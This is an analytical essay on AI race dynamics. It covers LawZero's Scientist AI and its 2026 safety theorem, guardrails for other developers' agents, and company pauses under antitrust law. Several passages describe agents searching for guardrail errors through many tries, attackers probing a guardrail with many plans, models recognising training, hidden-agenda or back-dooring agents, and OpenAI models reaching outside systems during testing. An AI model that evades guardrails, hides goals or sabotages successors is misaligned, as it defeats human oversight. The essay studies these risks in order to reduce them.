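| 1.97 times | About 3 months |
| 3 times | 6 weeks |

If agents don't speed up research, a developer that abstains from using them loses only sales, which a rich company could tolerate for years. If they make research 1.1 times as fast, the developer still has time to persuade others to join it. At METR's figure for the speedup at Anthropic, a developer that started level with its rivals would be almost a year behind after a year, and further behind if agents kept improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

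Drexler would object that research doesn't need agents in the dangerous sense, since specialised systems could propose designs, run tests and find bugs while people guided the work from outside. A non-agentic developer could use its own models for some of this, which would lower *f*. It could also recover much of the lost speed by renting coding agents from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would be helping to pay for the systems it refuses to build and trusting those systems with the code of its next model. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation was the "most crazy, dangerous bet" in the field.

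### Where answers alone can still sell

Amdahl's law also implies that human involvement adds little delay when other steps take much longer. If a system recommends a treatment in one minute, a doctor considers it for ten, and the treatment takes six weeks, removing the doctor saves almost no time. The same is true of scientific predictions that take months to test. In such fields, a non-agentic system can compete on the quality of its answers, and laws may require a person to decide anyway.

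In forecasting, a well-documented case, the forecaster supplies a probability and the client decides what to do about it. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. An insurer or a ministry could now get forecasts of professional quality from software, and start-ups are trying to sell such forecasts.

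These scores measure forecast quality, not income. Agent companies can also compete in forecasting because, as Gwern's trivial proof implies, they can sell answers as well as actions. A bot that searches for its own evidence is already something of an agent, and probably forecasts better as a result. A developer that specializes in non-agentic systems would be safest from this competition where customers value a system that cannot act. These customers might include courts, regulators and companies that need an independent check on somebody else's agents.

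### Companies, nonprofits and public programmes

A company at the frontier has to sell enough to pay for its computers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it could hardly meet by selling forecasts. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading developers have the money to test a different approach but focus entirely on small changes to the current one, because they are so afraid of falling behind. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might be more willing to take the risk, but neither could name one.

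A large company that gave up agents on its own would also do little about other companies' agents. Its customers could move to a rival within days, so about as many agents would be in use as before. Total risk would fall mainly because the company would not be running powerful agents in its own laboratory.

A nonprofit such as LawZero doesn't need customers, so losing the market for agents can't bankrupt it. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026 and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support, but Bengio thinks a frontier model would cost billions. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. LawZero's $35 million would buy that much AI for 58 researchers for one year. Even LawZero now plans to build an agent on top of its non-agentic predictor, because Bengio accepts that the world is demanding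 agents.

Public programmes can stay non-agentic most easily when their task doesn't depend on keeping up with the frontier. A state weather service can publish forecasts for decades without selling anything or matching the most capable agents. A public body that wanted to predict what the newest agents would do would have to keep up, because its predictions would become less reliable as those agents pulled ahead of its own systems.

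## Scientist AI in a world where competitors deploy agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a powerful system without goals. As a nonprofit, LawZero does not need to sell agents, but its decision not to build them does not make other developers' agents safer. Scientist AI can substantially lower the total risk only if others use or copy it.

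### Theories, probabilities and no goals

The Scientist AI design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the available data. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is correct, averaging over all the plausible theories instead of relying on the best one.

Bayes' rule weights each theory by multiplying its prior probability by how probable it makes the data. In this design, the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight and matches it only if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

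Splitting the system into a world model and an inference machine should also reduce the data it needs. The rules of Go take about a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. The inference machine could similarly learn partly from examples simulated with the world model's theories. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields.

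Several features of the design are meant to keep the system from having goals. The system learns to explain a fixed set of data and gets no reward for anything that happens after it answers. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the prior, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception, since a forecast that a candidate will win may help the candidate win. For these, users can ask for the probability in a hypothetical world where the answer has no influence.

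Human writing is full of goals, mistakes and lies, and a language model that learns to continue it may pick these up. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text with different labels. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company made the claim, and the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true.

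### What the 2026 theorem proves

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to put an upper bound on the chance of this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor compared with giving no answers.

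The theorem sorts predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

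The proof takes only a few lines, because if no band has a dangerous share above C × R, the average over all bands can't exceed it either. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements.

The argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to severely harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

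That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the argument is much weaker if the errors have a common cause. For example, if 1% of predictors share a single misunderstanding that produces all 10,000 errors, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, then 1% of predictors are dangerous.

The argument about C rests on what the paper calls consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training therefore doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, but it could still favour them by accident if a feature it rewards were correlated with danger.

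The full safety case needs several conditions:

| Condition | Why the case needs it | How well anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training ignores the effects of the predictor's answers | Otherwise the predictor could learn to steer events | Hard to certify from behaviour alone |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Keeps R small | Tests can refute this but not confirm it |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Keeps C small | Only indirect tests exist |
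| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | Otherwise even the ideal answers could do harm | Assumed |
| The ideal predictor is safe enough over its whole period of use | Many small, acceptable risks can add up to a large one | Must be checked for each use |

To test the second condition, researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. If they found many, R would not be small, but finding none could just mean that they had searched badly.

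A weaker result holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one, which is safe if the last condition in the table holds. This result does not rule out a dangerous predictor appearing partway through training or when there is too little computing power.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain summary of the Scientist AI work, describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, and not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Even a perfectly honest predictor can miss a danger that nothing in its data reveals.

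### One action through the guardrail

LawZero's first planned use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other developers' agents. *AI Safety* mentions an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose the agent works for a bank, the patch changes the login system, and the harm to avoid is the theft of customers' data within a month. The guardrail's check could go as follows, with invented numbers.

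1. The agent submits the patch before anything runs, with a note saying that the patch is safe. The guardrail treats the note only as evidence that the agent wrote it.
2. The guardrail works out what the bank's safety rule might mean, for instance whether stolen names count if the thief gets no account numbers.
3. It finds one odd line of code with two possible explanations. There is a 90% chance that the line is a harmless leftover from testing, in which case the chance of theft stays at its usual 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that the line is a back door, in which case the chance of theft is 19%. The average is about 2%.
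4. It compares the odds of theft with and without the patch. The patch makes them about 20 times as high, and the bank has set the limit at twice as high, so the guardrail blocks the patch and alerts an engineer.

A checker that used only the more likely explanation would have reported a 0.1% risk and approved the patch. Averaging over explanations, as Bengio and colleagues designed the system to do, is therefore an advantage in a guardrail, provided that the explanations it considers include the back door.

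The comparison in the last step assumes that doing nothing is safe. Suppose instead that attackers are already using the hole the patch repairs, and that leaving it open carries a 5% chance of theft. The patch then lowers the risk from 5% to 2%, so the guardrail allows it despite the one-in-ten chance of a back door. Installing it may be better than doing nothing, but it would be better still for the bank to demand a clean patch. In their July paper, Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

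The bank decides whether to install the guardrail, what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and it can switch the guardrail off. It has a selfish reason to keep the guardrail on, since it would bear much of the cost of a theft. An automatic check should also be much faster than a person's approval, so it avoids some of the pressure that leads firms to remove human approval. But the bank's guardrail doesn't protect the customers of another bank that runs the same agent without one.

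### If rivals install it

In the invented example of three developers, one developer cut its risk to 2% while the others stayed at 10% each, and the total risk was 20.6%. If this developer also gives its rivals a guardrail that halves their risk to 5% each, the total falls to 11.6%.

| What the rivals do | Risk at each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither installs the guardrail | 2%, 10%, 10% | 20.6% |
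| One installs it | 2%, 5%, 10% | 16.2% |
| Both install it | 2%, 5%, 5% | 11.6% |
| Both install it, but it removes only a fifth of their risk | 2%, 8%, 8% | 17.1% |

The developer's own caution lowers the total by 6.5 points, and sharing the guardrail lowers it by about nine more. A good guardrail that rivals accept would therefore lower the total more than the developer's own caution does.

Halving rivals' risk would be hard for a guardrail. It can stop only the actions that pass through it. If 60% of a rival's risk comes from actions the guardrail checks, it has to prevent 83% of that portion to halve the total. OpenAI's models reached outside systems during a test in July 2026 and during training in September, so a guardrail installed only on finished products would have missed both incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own monitors, so a new guardrail would have to halve the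 risk that remains after those monitors have caught the easier cases.

Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. A nonprofit with a small budget will struggle to meet that condition.

Rivals that trust the guardrail may give their agents more freedom or release them sooner. If a rival lets its agents take twice as many dangerous actions because the guardrail halves the risk of each one, its risk returns to about 10%.

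Scientist AI does not directly constrain an agent whose owner refuses to use it as a guardrail. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and suggests that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. It proposes using Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely.

### Research that everyone can use

Scientist AI could also reduce the risk from agents it never checks by speeding up safety research. It would propose competing theories, then suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. An experiment can't do this if both theories predict the same result. If two theories are equally likely, and one gives a result a 90% chance while the other gives it 10%, the experiment provides on average about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to settle which is right. None of this requires an agent, because people would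 run the experiment and add the result to the data.

The main reason to use a Scientist AI for safety research is that it would be easier to trust than an agent. An agent with hidden goals could sabotage its successor's design, for example by proposing code with a back door that nobody can detect. A Scientist AI, as a predictor without goals, would have no reason to do this.

Published safety methods can help every developer, which could change the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can race or pace themselves. When the firms' safety research runs at half the speed of a racing firm, they cannot sustain joint pacing unless racing carries a risk of at least 0.5 per unit of time. If Scientist AI raised safety research to three quarters of a racing firm's speed, that cutoff would fall to 0.25. Two firms facing a risk of 0.4 could then sustain a slowdown, even if neither had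 adopted a non-agentic design.

Defensive work on software might benefit less. In Project Glasswing, people could not check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them, so a predictor that found more would only add to the backlog. But a predictor that could accurately judge which reports were real and whether a proposed fix would work could save the volunteers a lot of time.

Better predictions are as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safer. A system that can forecast which safety method will work can probably also forecast which training method will produce the strongest agent. LawZero can refuse to answer outsiders' questions about building stronger agents, but a rival that copied the design could ask its own system the same questions.

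### A demonstration for other developers

Developers might copy Scientist AI if LawZero showed that they would give up little by doing so. Bengio told Wiblin that they could keep almost all of their data and techniques, and would mainly have to change the training objective and the format of the data. He also thinks the resulting model might be more capable than current ones, because it would learn to work out what is true.

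Wiblin doubted this, since the companies would presumably invest in the approach if it were better. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand it, and admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics. He published it in July, which weakens that explanation. His other explanation, that the companies fear falling behind, still holds, and a working system would probably persuade them more than the mathematics.

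A good demonstration could also make restraint more attractive to states. In the simple race to superintelligence described earlier, winning was worth 10 and disaster −90, and the race stopped being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster reached 10%. Suppose that two states that both refrained from building superintelligent agents could still get a benefit worth 5 each from non-agentic AI. Building alone would then have to be worth more than 5, rather than more than 0, which it is only if the chance of disaster is below 5%. Two governments that put that chance at 7% would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that it may be easier to agree on global rules if people can get many of AI's benefits safely.

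### From predictor to agent

In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio conceded that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He said he could have explained his work better, because he had concentrated on predictors without goals. His emphasis had changed more than his plan, since he had already written in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to explore how to design safe agents on the same foundation.

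In the basic method, a program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then picks an action with a high probability. Wiblin pointed out that people used to object to the proposal because this method so easily turns an honest predictor into an agent.

The danger is that an agent will search for mistakes in the guardrail that checks its actions. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio explains that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that proposes a single harmful action has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved. If the agent can try 1,000 different harmful actions, and the guardrail's errors are independent,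 the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

Part of Bengio's remedy is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and reject questions it can't answer reliably. If this caught nine in ten of its mistakes, the agent's chance of success in 1,000 tries would fall to about 10%. But 10,000 tries would bring it back to 63%, so the remedy works only if the agent can't search much harder than the guardrail's designers expected. Bengio also says that a modified form of training can give the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

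The July theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, which LawZero describes as a subject of current research. The original case for Scientist AI was that a system without goals has no reason to resist shutdown or deceive anyone. An agentic Scientist AI does pursue goals and can act, so the remaining argument is that people have written those goals down and can inspect them, and that the underlying predictor has no other goals.

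That is a weaker argument, because written goals can be wrong. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need a perfect definition because their predictor isn't searching for ways around it. An agent that picks the most effective of thousands of plans may well find the loopholes. The 2025 paper also warned that asking the system for plans of action could bring back dangerous subgoals, even if nobody had trained it with rewards.

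The extension makes the proposal much easier for a company to adopt alone, because the company could keep selling agents. Those agents would compete with rivals' agents that learn from the results of long tasks. Under its training rules, the predictor cannot learn from the effects of its own answers, so LawZero still has to show that an agent built on the predictor can be as skilled as the rivals' agents.

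### Whether it will arrive in time

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). The grant is about six times what LawZero had raised by April. It will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to obtain computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

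Even so, the grant would cover only about a tenth of a $2 billion frontier model, and Bengio expects the cost to be in the billions. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

There is very little experimental evidence for Scientist AI so far. LawZero's *Research* lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitates a technique that developers have used in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is in training. That is a reason to distrust a model that behaves well in tests, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the main tests of their assumptions to future work. They also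 describe what data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method.

Critics think Scientist AI may come too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio told Wiblin that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if none is sure to work, and that he sees no better path. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI will be ready in time.

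The better reply is that LawZero can build its system in stages. Bengio and colleagues planned from the start to adapt an existing language model into a first guardrail, and to build the full system from scratch later. The first guardrail could be ready much sooner and would cost far less. However, the theorem doesn't cover this version, because it applies only to a predictor trained on labelled data from the beginning. The guardrail might also inherit undesirable behaviour from the underlying model.

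LawZero can adapt an open-weight model into a guardrail without anyone's permission, but the best open-weight models are months behind the top closed ones, so the guardrail would often have to check agents more capable than itself. To avoid this, LawZero would need a leading developer to give it access to a stronger model.

A delay matters less for a guardrail than for a demonstration. Firms can add a guardrail to agents they already use, as long as it is good enough and no catastrophe has happened yet. A demonstration has to persuade developers to change their methods, which will be harder after they have spent several more years and hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

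### Hidden knowledge and copied predictors

Another objection is that nobody knows how to make a model's answers reflect everything it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For instance, a model might have learned to recognise a back door without using this knowledge in its answer.

As a partial solution, Scientist AI must estimate whether a claim is true whenever the data record that somebody made it, so it is trained to answer questions about facts as well as about what people say. It must also write its explanations in ordinary language and assign a probability to each step. The training objective penalises explanations whose steps don't support the conclusion.

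In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues admit that this isn't enough to solve the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. But they argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden goal could do serious harm only through a long series of coordinated wrong answers, which the theorem shows are unlikely. This result depends on R and C being small, so the argument will convince only people who already accept the theorem's main assumptions.

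The predictor is also dangerous because anyone who obtains it can build an unguarded agent on it, as people can with a language model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further guardrails, tight security and laws. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove the guardrails, so most of the protection would have to come from security.

Scientist AI can make rivals' agents safer only if the rivals can use it as a guardrail, but every copy LawZero shares is another chance for someone to turn it into an agent. LawZero could instead keep Scientist AI on its own computers and let companies submit their agents' proposed actions for checking. The companies would then have to show LawZero confidential work and wait for its replies. An attacker could also submit 1,000 plans and carry out the one with the highest estimated harm. Answering only "allowed" or "blocked", without the estimated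 probability of harm, would give the attacker less help.

A stolen predictor would add little harm if it were no more capable than open-weight models, which can already run as agents. The theft would do the most harm if LawZero succeeded in building a frontier system.

### Bengio's terms for a treaty

Bengio doesn't think Scientist AI would be enough even if it worked. He told Wiblin that he now considers a small group using AI to seize power more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter. A predictor without goals would give a dictator the same honest answers it would give anyone else.

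He therefore wants an international agreement, which a group of countries could start before others join. In the simplest version, members would promise to develop advanced AI only by methods with strong safety assurances, such as Scientist AI. They would also promise not to use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits.

The promises about domination and sharing would make coming second less terrible, which in *Racing to the Precipice* lets the leader be more careful. But laggards would have good reason to doubt these promises, because a country would have to keep them after it had won, when others might be unable to punish it for breaking them.

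Bengio also wants control of the strongest AI to extend beyond one or two companies or governments. Judging by the race models, this would usually increase the danger if it meant many separate projects. Members of his coalition could avoid this by deciding together what a few shared projects may do.

Inspectors would have to verify the promise to use safe methods. They could not confirm that a developer had followed Scientist AI's training rules just by questioning the finished model, since Bengio and colleagues themselves say that consequence invariance is hard to certify from behaviour. The inspectors would have to examine the training code and data, which companies and governments guard closely.

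## Attempts to coordinate a slowdown among companies

Companies could agree on a slowdown much sooner than states could negotiate a treaty. In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest American laboratories said that AI development should go more slowly. Agreeing on terms is harder, partly because each company fears that its rivals won't comply, and partly because American competition law may forbid such a deal.

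### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and publishes no related research.
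3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out what went wrong and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under the third step, a failure by any developer stops all of them, so each has a reason to help the others pass by sharing its safety methods. Without this step, a developer that found a danger would fall behind rivals that had not looked for one.

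The scheme could be voluntary or rest on a contract between developers, separate contracts with one auditor, or a law. Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because nobody could enforce it. They consider the single-auditor version the best compromise between effectiveness and what companies might accept, and think the law should eventually require pauses.

The paper leaves the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. It also lists several ways the scheme could fail. A developer could train its models to pass the tests, or break its contract and pay the penalty. The front-runner could trigger a pause in bad faith to protect its position, and a laggard could do so to catch up. If companies kept improving their methods on small models during a pause, they could apply a year's worth of improvements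 at once when it ended, and capabilities would jump.

Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that China would catch up during a pause, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason no longer holds, now that the best Chinese models are only months behind.

Amazon, Google, Samsung and other companies made a weaker pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. As Fortune (2024) pointed out, the pledge had no legal force, defined no thresholds and did not cover companies that had not signed. Unlike the third step of the 2023 scheme, it also did not require companies to stop if another company's model was dangerous.

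The events of summer 2026 resembled a voluntary attempt at a slowdown. Anthropic paused some training after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it did so in response to its own failures. By early September, no other leading laboratory had disclosed a pause. Even after the break-in, public pressure alone did not produce an industry-wide pause.

### Anthropic's terms for a joint pause

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A deal among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not be enough, since all three are American. Anthropic wrote only that it "expects" it would join such a pause, which is a weaker commitment than headlines about the essay suggested.

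The essay says a pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to adjudicate, but it doesn't propose any of these. The single-auditor version of the 2023 scheme shows what they might look like.

| What the parties must settle | Answer in the single-auditor version | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the pause | A model fails the auditor's tests | Deciding which results are dangerous enough |
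| What ends it | Models reach the safety threshold | Nobody may know how to make them safe enough |
| Who adjudicates | The auditor | Companies must trust it with decisions worth billions |
| How they verify compliance | The auditor has access to the models | A company could hide a model or a training run |

The trigger for a slowdown would be especially hard to define for the danger Anthropic had in mind, AI that builds its own successors. It would have to measure how fast research is going, which a test of whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't do. Anthropic later had trouble deciding whether its own progress had doubled in speed, and under an agreement, rival companies would have to accept one another's judgments about that.

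OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's position after the Hugging Face break-in. In late July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that this was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace in September but added that "the details need working through".

The White House was much less receptive. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the companies would want rules that could bankrupt them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Yet his administration had already delayed individual models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration suspended Anthropic's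 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

### Whether the leader gains from a freeze

Some critics see Anthropic's call for a pause as a way to protect its lead. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed to go public the week before the June essay, and had recently overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge about Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares the proposal to drug companies designing an approval process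 so costly that it keeps cheap generics off the market.

The critics are right that a joint freeze would suit the leader better than a lone pause. In 1958, American advisers likewise expected a halt to nuclear tests to preserve their country's advantage. But the benefit to the leader depends largely on what the companies freeze. If they all stop training, the leader can go on selling the best model without fear that a rival will overtake it. If they only agree not to go beyond the most capable existing model, the others can catch up.

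On 12 September, Berkowitz reports, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which was a reasonable test of their sincerity. OpenAI halted its most advanced training later that month, though because of a security failure. Anthropic has since delayed the pre-training of its next model until at least January 2027. This delay is evidence against the charge that the company only wants to hamper its rivals, since a company with that aim would probably not start by delaying its own model.

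A leading company's selfish motive for a joint slowdown would not make the slowdown less safe, but it is a good reason not to let that company decide when a pause starts and ends. Companies that are behind may also want something in return for accepting permanent second place, as Britain did when it obtained American weapon designs.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

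The statement does not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to arrange a pause later but did not want one now.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July that compares signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

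| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people were more likely to sign than these shares suggest. Those who signed included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

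The signatories differed on whether a slowdown was necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement played down the danger, because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it brought in more signatures.

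Signing required very little of the companies, since governments would do much of the work and any slowdown would come later. OpenAI's endorsement says only that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was suspicious of such declarations because technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what they publicly support. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Support for audits would be better evidence of a company's intentions, because a joint slowdown can't work without outside checks.

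Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, backed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* and called for mandatory rules.

### The lawmakers' framework and the September endorsements

On 3 September, Bores and four other state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The five had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, California and Illinois. They proposed that the companies negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties be able to verify compliance. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

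Their statement leaves the companies to set the speed limit, the tests and the penalties. It also calls for an agreement between competitors. Federal competition law treats such agreements more severely than any other conduct, and state legislators can't change that law.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman and then Hassabis agreed later that day.

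These endorsements lack the terms that a full conditional commitment needs: who must stop, what they must stop doing and how anyone would know. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said before that they would stop if others did, but without these terms, each company can say that the condition is still unmet.

Amodei's essay did contain one specific step. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, with badges, desks and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both companies have begun to do this. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had such access (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

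Each company could take this step alone, and it would also help to verify a later agreement. The essay's more ambitious aim is common limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The companies would have to agree on those limits, and Amodei wanted the government's help with that.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how a court might apply it to a joint pause.

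The court would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement. If each had decided independently to pause, Section 1 would not apply, even if they all paused in the same week.

If there was an agreement, the court would ask what it restricted. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat a deal to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering its justification. A pause looks like such a deal, because competitors agree not to develop or release products for a time.

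The companies might persuade the court to apply the rule of reason, but safety could still fail as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition was good, and engineers could not argue that their profession was an exception.

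Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different. An engineer's client has a contract and can choose another engineer, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had decided this, and losing would be expensive because successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages. For example, if a pause lasted six months and cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month, the damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million. A company worth $2 trillion could pay that, so it might worry more about years of litigation and a court order to end the pause.

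The legal risk depends on which version of the 2023 scheme the companies choose.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Low |
| Contract between developers | The contract and its penalties | The other developers | High |
| Single auditor | Its own contract with the auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still real |
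| Legal requirement | A statute | A regulator | Largely removed |

Among private agreements to pause, those with stronger commitments carry more antitrust risk. Promises, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties would all make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help prove that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

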